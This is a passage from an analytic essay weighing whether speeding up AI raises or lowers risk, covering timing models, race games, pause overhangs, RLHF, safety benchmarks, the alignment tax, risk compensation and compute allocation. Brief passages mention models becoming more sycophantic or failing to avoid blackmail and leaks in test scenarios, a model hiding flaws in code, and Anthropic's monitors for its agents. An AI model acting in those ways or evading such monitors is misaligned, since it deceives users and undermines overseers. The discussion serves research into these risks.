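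But someone who counts ordinary deaths will put *b* much higher. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few per cent. He noted that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even worse odds, because they will otherwise die anyway and AI might prevent that.

### Bostrom's case for hurrying, then stopping

Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste* depended on counting future generations. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves them out and asks what would be best for people already alive. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient tomorrow, but the disease will certainly do so later, and the patient has to decide how long to wait for a better surgeon.

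He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and give them about 1,400. If the choice were between building it now and never building it, they should accept any risk below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years. If AI added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would be 33%.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends more caution when waiting gives safety research time to reduce the risk. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, it recommends a delay of about eight months. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the delay grows to 2.6 years, because distant centuries of life count for less. At an initial risk of 50%, Christiano's estimate for companies that press ahead as fast as they can, the best delay is more than nine years even without that discount.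 Someone who shares Christiano's fears could therefore accept this model, including its optimistic assumptions about medicine, and still favour a long pause.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety research always moves at the same pace. He expects researchers to learn fastest just after a company has built AGI, when they can test the actual system and use it to help with the work. They would solve the easy problems within months, and progress would slow after a year or two. In many versions of this model, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then hold it back for a few months or years.

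The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That description fits the first half of the plan, but the second half is a pause. The plan's main weakness is that it demands the most restraint at the worst time. A company would have to leave the most valuable machine in history idle while its rivals caught up, and a misaligned system might do serious damage during testing, before anyone decided to launch it.

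The eight-month figure also rests on a death rate that is too high. Bostrom's model turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. But by his own count, about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year, which is under 0.8% of the world's population. Most people have 40 years left because they are young and unlikely to die soon. If we use the actual death rate and let it rise slightly as people age, the same calculation gives a best delay of around ten years. His broader point still holds, since people still die while we wait, but the model supports haste much less than its headline numbers imply.

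The best launch date also differs from person to person. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. An 80-year-old with cancer and a healthy 20-year-old could agree on every fact about AI and still want launches a decade apart. He thinks giving priority to the worse off would favor an earlier launch. He also warns that this analysis is not a policy, because nobody can simply set the date.

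### What is extra wealth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year it is used. People must decide how long to run it.

How long people should run the AI depends on how much they value being alive compared with being richer. American estimates put the value of a year of life at around $250,000, about six times the average person's annual consumption. In Jones's model, people should run the AI until that multiple equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is ten. The multiple starts at six and rises as people grow richer, because they have more to live for and gain less from extra consumption.

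How quickly it rises depends on the curvature of utility, or how fast extra consumption loses its value, which Jones writes as γ. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last. People should then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, happiness from consumption has a ceiling, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly danger is 2% instead of 1%, growth divided by risk is five, which is already below six, and they should never switch the AI on.

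In a second model, all the extinction risk comes on the day people adopt the technology. The table gives the highest risk they should accept.

| Curvature of utility | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

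When γ is 2, the prospect of infinite wealth hardly changes how much extinction risk people would accept, because those who already have plenty gain little from having more. But they would accept a 29% risk to halve the death rate, which in the model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones explains that extra years of life are "in the same units" as the danger, so they don't lose value as extra consumption does. The usual economic case for AI, that it will make us rich, is therefore a weak reason to risk extinction, and the medical case is much stronger. If AI's medical benefits turned out to need decades of clinical trials, most of the reason for accepting a large risk would disappear.

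Jones says that his values for the yearly danger are "completely made up". He also lists several omissions from his models, including the options of spending on safety to lower the risk and waiting for it to fall. He treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people feel that extinction is far worse. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses. A 2025 correction revealed a coding error in the original results. With the corrected code, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

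Jones's first model has a more basic limit. It can help decide how far to take AI, including whether to stop, but it gives no reason to go slowly. If AI brought half the growth each year at half the yearly risk, people would take twice as long to become equally rich, and the total danger would be the same.

### Can faster growth prevent a catastrophe?

Trammell, an economist, and Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, make the most serious argument that faster progress can reduce risk. They start by observing that halting progress is dangerous if any risky technology already exists. If the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe stayed at 0.1% a year, civilisation would have about a 37% chance of surviving for 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of surviving for 5,000. It can have a long future only if the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero. If technology will bring that about,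 faster progress means fewer years at each dangerous stage on the way. Otherwise, a catastrophe will eventually happen however fast or slow progress is.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why the risk might fall. As people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Economists have described a similar pattern in pollution, called a Kuznets curve, in which pollution may rise while a country industrialises and fall once its people are rich enough to prioritise clean air. Trammell and Aschenbrenner propose an "existential risk Kuznets curve".

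In their illustrative simulation, the danger begins in 1949, reaches 0.1% a year today, and keeps rising until about 2049. Civilisation has about a 65% chance of lasting indefinitely from now on. In the model, advancing all technology by ten years at once would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. That gain would disappear if rushing through the decade added a little over one percentage point of step risk because people had less time to prepare.

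Some accelerationists have drawn a much bolder conclusion. *AI acceleration*, a post in the newsletter Faster, Please!, suggests that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". It argues that if reaching safe AI takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 leaves less time exposed to danger. But going faster helps only if the danger comes from the time between the steps, not from the steps themselves.

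Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result applies only when *every* technology speeds up together, including the ones that make people safer. In their example of what can happen otherwise, the yearly danger equals the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, which shrinks over time on a schedule that nobody can speed up. If technology advances slowly enough, the dangers of all future years add up to a finite amount, and civilisation may survive. If it advances too fast for the shrinking factor to offset, the total is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. Frontier AI companies are speeding up one technology, not all of them, so this example may describe them better than the main result does.

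For step risk, the effect of speed depends on whether advances become more dangerous when they come close together. If doubling the pace exactly doubles the yearly danger, the total stays the same, because the same advances take half as many years. Speed raises the total if the yearly danger more than doubles, perhaps because the same few inspectors have twice as many new models to check, and lowers it if the danger less than doubles. Some precautions favour speed because they cover many projects at once, such as testing a city's sewage for signs of a new disease. Others, such as the safety equipment in each laboratory, have to grow with the number of experiments.

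The argument also depends on governments responding sensibly to danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) objects that an AI's values might become fixed before anyone realised that growth was raising the risk, in which case the spending on safety might never come. A commenter in an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, argued that states build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and that they can be just as afraid when they are rich. The United States was the richest country in history when it built its largest nuclear arsenal.

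In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that some positive rate of technological growth minimises total risk, and that this rate "may easily be high". Faster growth increases both wealth and safety up to that rate, but beyond it people have to choose between them. This is probably right in general, and it means that whether speed conflicts with safety depends on the current pace. A world with no technological progress could safely speed up a little, but that doesn't show whether companies that replace their best models every few months have already passed the safest speed.

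### What changes when several companies race?

Jones, Bostrom, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner all imagine a single decision-maker who weighs the dangers for everyone, but no such person exists. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn address this problem in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). As Gan describes their model, firms in a race choose once how to divide resources between speed and safety, and a planner can face the same choice.

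An example with invented numbers shows why a race matters. Two companies are trying to build superintelligence. The winner has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it was careful and a 30% chance if it was hasty. A hasty company always beats a careful one. If both are careful or both are hasty, each has an even chance of winning. Each company values winning safely at 100, its rival winning safely at 20, and a catastrophe at zero.

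If both companies are careful, each can expect 54. A company that hurries while its rival is careful can expect 70, so it hurries. The rival can then expect 14 if it stays careful or 42 if it hurries, so it hurries too. Each company now expects 42 instead of 54, and the risk of catastrophe has tripled, without either improving its chance of winning.

Each company here must choose between speed and safety, because being cautious would lose it the race. If both slowed down together, they would be safer and neither would fall behind. People who say that no company can put safety first are often thinking of one competitor slowing down alone, whereas people who say that a slowdown would have few downsides are thinking of all the competitors slowing down together.

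The result changes if the companies mind losing less. Suppose each values its rival's safe victory at 60. If both are careful, each can expect 72, which is more than the 70 it would get by hurrying while the other stays careful. Each will therefore stay careful if it trusts the other to do so, but it will still hurry if it expects the other to hurry. Being able to check what the other is doing could then be enough to keep both companies careful, without any punishment for cheating.

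A game in which firms choose only once ignores that real companies watch each other and adjust. A company with a long lead can slow down without losing it, and rushing may not win, since a firm that releases a dangerous product can lose its customers. These objections weaken the prediction that everyone must race, but they don't support the assumption that somebody is choosing the best speed for the world.

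### Does a pause store up trouble?

Some people think a pause would make AI more dangerous later, even if companies could agree to one. In a scenario Bostrom describes, companies stop training stronger models, but engineers keep improving chips and algorithms. When the pause ends, developers have far more computing power than they have ever used, and AI advances in a sudden leap. Researchers call the unused capacity an *overhang*. People would also have missed the chance to get used to a series of slightly stronger systems. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists a version of this argument that she had heard, that faster work now makes progress smoother and that smoothness matters more than extra time.

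Some assumptions from Gan's scenario allow a rough estimate of the effect: the most dangerous stretch of AI development lasts 18 months, the supply of compute doubles every six months, and research speeds up with the square root of compute. Suppose companies pause research for a year at the start of this stretch but keep installing chips. When they resume, they have four times as much compute and work twice as fast. They finish only about five months later than they would have without the pause, and cross the dangerous stretch in about 11 months instead of 18.

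So an overhang can cancel more than half of a pause, but not all of it. Safety researchers would still have had a year to work on the existing models. Grace complains that people in these debates tend to treat any temporary delay as if it were no delay at all.

Moving faster through the dangerous levels of AI capability is not always riskier, either. Gan notes that an early pause followed by faster progress can lower the total risk even if nobody learns anything, because the world spends fewer months at those levels. Faster, Please! uses the same reasoning to argue for acceleration. Accelerationists who make this argument, but also oppose a pause because it would lead to faster progress through the dangerous levels, need to explain the difference. One possible explanation is that people learn mainly by living with each new generation of models, which would make a sudden jump in capability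 worse than steady progress. But in that case, slower steady progress would be safer still.

Governments could also prevent the overhang by restricting chips as well as training. Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban that covers computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. Such a ban would leave much less unused capacity to build up, but it would be far more intrusive. Inspectors would have to watch chip factories, data centres and perhaps university mathematics departments, and Bostrom warns that the machinery for enforcing a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism. The overhang argument is therefore a good objection to a pause on training alone, but the better objection to a broader ban is that it would give governments too much power.

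### Would a disaster slow AI more than caution would?

Another argument is that safety rules serve accelerationists' own goals. A visible disaster can turn the public against a technology for decades, so a little caution now may prevent a long halt later. The usual example is nuclear power. It has killed far fewer people than coal for the same amount of electricity, but the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima frightened voters more than coal smoke did. After Fukushima, Germany decided to give up nuclear power, and it closed its last reactors in 2023.

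Medicine has also had very long restrictions. Grace reports that the American drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the bacterial infection was killing 500,000 people a year. An accelerationist who thinks delay causes deaths should be alarmed that such a ban can last so long.

The nuclear example is weaker than it looks. American utilities were already cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island, because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. China kept building reactors after Fukushima. A public backlash can stop a technology in one country while rival countries continue developing it, especially if they see it as a source of military power. Even a government frightened by AI might decide to keep developing it for fear of falling behind.

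Companies also have only a weak incentive to act on the backlash argument. A company that spends an extra six months on testing bears all of the expense and delay, but if the testing prevents a scandal, every company keeps the public's trust, including those that were less careful. A rule that binds all of them would solve this problem, so the backlash argument supports regulation better than it supports voluntary restraint.

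Caution can provoke a backlash. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early and people decide it was pointless, they will be less willing to pause when it matters. If safety advocates predict a disaster that doesn't arrive, people may stop listening to them. He also fears that a campaign for a pause could drive AI companies to unite against critics and push out the researchers who worry about risk.

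The argument covers only disasters that people survive. A failed power station or a deadly cyberattack could turn voters against AI, but there would be no voters after human extinction. The argument therefore can't replace the safety advocates' main case, and someone who relied on it might concentrate on preventing embarrassing accidents and neglect the worst ones. It should appeal most to accelerationists like Andreessen, who dismiss the fear of extinction but dread regulation, because the accidents they do believe in are the ones most likely to lead to regulation.

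## Does safety research also speed AI up?

Formal models of AI risk mostly treat safety research and capability research as separate activities, but one experiment can serve both purposes. A method that makes a model do what people intend usually makes it more useful too, and revenue from useful models funds stronger ones. If the overlap is large, people don't always have to choose between safety and capability, but safety researchers may be hastening the technology they worry about.

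### How an alignment method made chatbots useful

After its first round of training, a language model can continue text well but follows instructions poorly. Developers have trained it only to predict the next word in web pages and books, so if someone asks for a soup recipe, it may add five more recipe requests, as a web page might. Alignment researchers saw this as a mild example of a problem they expected to become dangerous, in which a system does what its training rewarded instead of what its users want.

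Their remedy was *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), or preference training, which rewards a model for answers that people like. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI used it to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
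2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. From these rankings, the researchers trained a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people would prefer.
3. GPT-3 answered about 31,000 more prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted GPT-3's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model matters because 40 contractors could never have read every answer that the last step needs.

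The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The full-sized InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. The last step of its training took less than 2% of the computing used for GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, OpenAI would gain more by investing in alignment than by training a larger model. These models are now obsolete, but the result showed companies that an alignment method could improve a model with relatively little computing.

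The gains in safety were more mixed. When InstructGPT had to work only from a text the user supplied, it made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). It was no less biased, and because it followed instructions more closely, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when the researchers told it to be as biased as possible.

OpenAI also used RLHF to build ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. People disagree about how much the method contributed to ChatGPT's success. In the online discussion *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano, who had worked on InstructGPT, argued that training the model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that the public was mostly reacting to a stronger underlying model that was finally easy to use. A critic cited "Sydney", the Microsoft chatbot whose hostile replies embarrassed the company in early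 2023, as an example of what happens without RLHF, but relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. RLHF probably helped ChatGPT a good deal, but this evidence doesn't show that the product would have failed without it.

Developers first applied reinforcement learning to language models for alignment, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). They still use preference training to make assistants helpful and keep them within safety limits, but the *Guide* describes a newer kind of reinforcement learning as the dominant way to build reasoning models and *agents*, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. The newer kind uses a program to check whether the model's mathematical answer is correct or its code passes the tests, so the training doesn't need people's preferences. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) also reports a shift from preference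 alignment towards building capability directly. Alignment researchers don't deserve all the credit or blame for this shift, since engineers had long used reinforcement learning to build game-playing programs and would probably have tried it on language models anyway.

### Do safety tests measure anything besides capability?

One way to measure the overlap is to check whether more capable models also do better on safety tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) gave 26 chat models 12 standard tests of abilities such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They combined the results into one capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible (about 71%). They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, zero means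 they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
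| Human jailbreaks | It resists prompts that people wrote to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

For comparison, the math sections of the two main American college entrance exams have a correlation of 81.5%. By that standard, TruthfulQA is nearly another capability test. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety tests mostly tracked capability. They warned that a company could train a bigger model, see its truthfulness score rise, and advertise this as safety progress, a practice they call "safetywashing".

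For the properties at the top of the table, accelerationists can reasonably reply that the improvement is real whatever the company calls it. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is a better source of medical advice, and if scale alone brings that improvement, safety researchers can work on something else. But on the tests at the bottom, the more capable models did worse, flattering users more and showing more knowledge of weapons. The ETHICS result is also less reassuring than it looks, because the test measures whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, not whether it will avoid it.

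With only 26 models, a correlation of about 30% in either direction could easily be chance, although the largest correlations are unlikely to be. WMDP measures what a model knows, and a safeguard may stop the model from sharing it. The "around half" figure also depends on which tests the researchers chose.

Later work shows that whether a safety test appears to measure capability can depend on how it is scored and how many models are tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety tests for agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were unsafe. A score that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 71% with general knowledge. A score that counted only how many safe records the model recognised as safe had a correlation of 16%,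 but this had been 85% when the researchers had tested only nine models.

Wang and colleagues also found that models with more general knowledge tended to complete more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 60%) but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−44%). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compared 56 tests, helps explain why the results are mixed. Tests of the same capability tended to rank models in a similar order, but tests of refusal or bias often ranked them differently from other tests with the same label. If safety is several different things, capability can improve some of them and damage others. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, reports that safety training still made agents much less vulnerable than general improvement alone would predict.

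### What do safeguards cost?

Safety work often makes models less capable, so companies may not do it without pressure. Researchers call this loss of capability the *alignment tax* or *safety tax*. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning models as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training. If performance stays level or rises, the tax is zero.

InstructGPT showed a tax of this kind. Preference training lowered its scores on some reading and translation tests, though Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original text prediction back into the training. The loss has been larger in reasoning models. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training a model to reason had weakened its safeguards, and that training it to refuse harmful requests then weakened its reasoning. Reasoning accuracy fell by 15.16 points in one model and 14.64 in another. A gentler set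 of safety examples weakened reasoning less but also left the models less safe.

Much of this loss in reasoning ability seems to come from training on poorly matched safety examples. Developers often take these examples from a different model, which reasons differently from the one they are training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes rewriting the examples to suit the model being trained. Compared with ordinary training on the same material, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% with one set of examples and 21.2% with another, without making the models less safe. The loss has not disappeared, however, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier remedies still left a slight one.

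The tax could also rise again. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses the choice between models that reason in readable language and models that don't. Readable reasoning lets people check for bad intentions, but it could be slower or less effective. A company in a close race might then give up its best method of supervision for a modest gain.

Some safeguards deliberately remove a capability. In October 2026 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5%. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of ordinary programming,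 close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so the cuts probably did little harm to the skills most customers want.

The safeguard offset only a small part of the new model's progress. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% of the hacking tasks. Without the cuts, the new model would have gained about 57 percentage points over K3, and the cuts reduced that gain by less than ten points.

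Companies can recover the cost of some safeguards from their customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that build products on someone else's AI and lose money when it misbehaves. These firms will pay more for a safer model, which gives its developer a reason to make one. But the analysis leaves out catastrophic risk, where most of the victims would be neither the developer nor its customers. A bank, for example, will pay for a model that doesn't leak its clients' details, but has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger attack a power station.

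### When safer tools lead to riskier products

Even a safeguard that works perfectly may leave the world no safer. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled most of the benefit. Economists call this *risk compensation*. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that RLHF may have had a similar effect by making models reliable enough for companies to feel comfortable releasing more powerful ones.

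The essay works through a simple case. A laboratory chooses how capable a system to deploy, *C*, after other people have done an amount of safety work, *S*. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is exp(−*C*/*S*), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. A catastrophe is worth zero to the laboratory and survival is worth *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of a world without advanced AI. The laboratory therefore maximises

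(*C* + *k*)·exp(−*C*/*S*)

and its best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if *k* is larger than *S*.

If *k* is 1 and *S* is 2, the laboratory chooses a capability of 1 and accepts a 39% risk of catastrophe. If safety researchers then double *S* to 4, the risk would fall to 22% at the same capability. But the laboratory now prefers a capability of 3, which raises the risk to 53%. It considers itself better off because the larger gain outweighs the larger risk, though everyone else may disagree. If *k* is zero, the added capability exactly offsets any safety work, so the risk stays at 63%.

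These results depend on the formula, particularly its assumption that extra capability never loses its value. They show that compensation can outweigh a safeguard, but not that it usually does. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review of the evidence on people, which found that compensation depends on four things: whether people notice the safety measure, think it works, have a motive to take more risk, and control the situation. AI companies seem to meet all four conditions. They know what safeguards they have, test them, profit from stronger products, and decide what to release.

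Competition makes the problem worse. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which every company learns of a cheap new way to align its systems. Each can use it to lower risk at the same level of performance, or to raise performance at the same level of risk. If they all choose performance to beat their rivals, the safety benefit can disappear entirely, though total risk rises above its original level only under restrictive assumptions.

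In the same model, safety research does reduce risk when a company already builds the most powerful system it can. Such a company isn't limiting capability out of caution, so a new safeguard makes its system safer without leading it to build a more powerful one. In the numerical example, if the laboratory couldn't build a system with a capability above 1, doubling the safety work would cut the risk from 39% to 22%. Safety research may therefore do the most good at reckless companies. A commenter on the *Notes* thought this describes the present, because developers are holding back very little. The author largely agreed, but expected more restraint, and so more compensation, once systems offered enormous benefits along with enormous dangers.

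A legal limit on capability could have the same effect as a technical one, since a company couldn't trade the extra safety for a more powerful system. The limit has to apply to the right companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Weak rules for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe, while suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance together.

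Research that reveals danger, such as a test of whether a model can help make a weapon, is also less likely to backfire than a new safeguard, which gives developers a reason to be less careful. Evidence of danger gives them a reason to be more careful, and it may bring rival developers closer to agreement about the risk. That agreement matters because the company that worries least is most likely to press ahead.

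Whether Moonshot's cuts made the world safer depends on what it would have done without them. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, quotes the company's aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". DeepSeek's rival open model had scored 85.7% on the same hacking test. K3.1 Pro scored lower than that with the cuts and would have scored higher without them. If Moonshot would otherwise have published the uncut model's weights, the cuts left hackers with a weaker tool. If it would otherwise have kept the uncut model on its own servers, where it could watch for misuse, the cuts made possible a release that gave the public more hacking ability.

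### Should safety researchers hold back useful work?

Safety researchers disagree about what to do when their work would also help companies build stronger models. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) advises them to avoid "general capabilities externalities", side effects that make AI more capable overall, and to report any alongside their safety results. It argues that safety research should improve safety more than ordinary progress would. Some researchers go further and keep ideas secret. The opposing view is that secrecy slows safety research most of all, because others can't use safeguards they don't know about.

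In the argument over RLHF, Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT brought powerful AI one to four weeks closer. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, and was even more worried that the release had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race. If each year of waiting lowers the risk from AI by 10%, as in an earlier example, losing four weeks raises the risk by less than 1% of its original level, and losing 16 weeks raises it by about 3%. A method that made AI even 5% less dangerous would be worth publishing on either estimate. However, the weeks just before superintelligence might matter far more than average weeks, and the calculation leaves out the harm from a race, which is much harder to reverse than the loss of a few weeks.

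Some safety researchers think capability research can help safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a careful developer that hurries only because a less careful rival is close behind. Anything that makes this developer more productive lets it spend more on safety. The essay concedes that this advantage shrinks as staff change jobs and rivals copy products. It also assumes the developer really is careful. A company that acts mainly to satisfy regulators or its own employees may choose the safeguards that look best to them, and greater productivity wouldn't change that.

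A general rule for or against publishing safety research would be a mistake. If a discovery mostly helps companies build stronger models, and someone else will soon make it anyway, a safety researcher loses little by waiting to publish. But if every developer needs a safeguard, keeping it secret stops others from using it. The decision is harder for methods like RLHF, which do a lot to make models both stronger and safer.

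Some training methods have made models both more truthful and more profitable, so safety and capability don't always exclude each other. That doesn't mean every speed-up is safe. Customers reward companies for the kinds of safety they notice, so faster commercial progress will tend to bring reliable, obedient products, but it gives companies much less reason to protect people who aren't their customers.

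## What follows from both kinds of research needing the same chips?

Even an experiment that serves only safety uses chips that a company could have used to train a stronger model or answer customers' questions. The company has to decide how much compute to give up for safety, and outside researchers have to manage with whatever chips and models they can get. Safety and speed can therefore conflict even among people who agree about the danger. But dependence on chips also gives governments a way to control AI that they would lack if people could build frontier models on laptops.

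### Why safety researchers want frontier models

Some safety research needs almost no compute. A mathematician can use pencil and paper to study how a clever system might cheat a test. But many of the most important questions are about what the most capable models do, and researchers can't answer them by studying weaker models. For example, studying a model that is too weak to write a large program won't reveal how a more capable model would hide a flaw in one.

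Testing a safeguard can also require training the same model twice. Moonshot needed a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without its cuts to measure how much they had weakened the model's hacking skills.

Supervising AI agents also uses chips. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic monitors its own agents. In August 2026 the agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automated system that checks actions before the agents carry them out blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 conversations a week, of which people read about 50.

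Automated AI research will probably make compute matter more. According to IT之家, Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. If models do most of the research, a safety team with few chips will in effect have few researchers.

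Anthropic says that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so a small share of the chips doesn't prove that the effort is small. The point is fair, but it is also convenient for a company that gives safety research a small share. Even if safety research needs fewer chips, it may still not have enough.

### What can outsiders reach?

Five American companies have most of the compute at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each was using in December 2025 for research, training and inference together. The unit is one H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI.

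| Company | Best estimate, in H100 equivalents | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

A company with a million of these chips could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. By comparison, Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that opened in Britain in 2025, has 5,448 chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. That is about 0.3% of OpenAI's total, and scientists in many fields share them.

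Epoch AI estimates that the five companies probably used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, so a university could rent some of the rest if it had the money. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, 10,000 chips would cost about $15 million a month, far more than most research grants.

Academics can save money by studying models that companies have already trained. If a company sells access to a model, researchers can send it questions and record its answers, but they can't inspect or change its parameters. With open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, they can do both. They still can't repeat the original training with one thing changed, which is often the best way to find out why a model behaves badly.

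Public institutes can also negotiate access. The British government's AI Security Institute has tested many models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to go further and let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says they would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. This would solve much of the problem for a few evaluators, as long as the company keeps inviting them.

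Safety researchers who want to study the newest models therefore have a strong reason to join the companies building them, or at least to stay on good terms with them. Some of the people most worried about frontier AI work for its developers, which makes the two camps harder to separate. Relying on these companies for access also makes independent criticism harder, since a researcher who loses access may be unable to continue the research.

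### How do companies divide their chips?

In October 2026 Anthropic filed a registration statement, the document an American company must publish before selling shares to the public. Gan reports that the filing describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. *Fungible* means interchangeable, so the same chip could be used to answer a customer's question in the morning, test a safeguard in the afternoon and help train a stronger model at night.

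The companies put much of their compute into building the next model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D) in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. It estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, about a 60/40 split. Anthropic's filing suggests that the R&D share has since grown. By Gan's reading, paying customers accounted for at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest includes free users and internal use as well as research.

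Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies use most of their R&D compute to try out ideas at different scales, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. A minority goes into the final training of models that the public will see.

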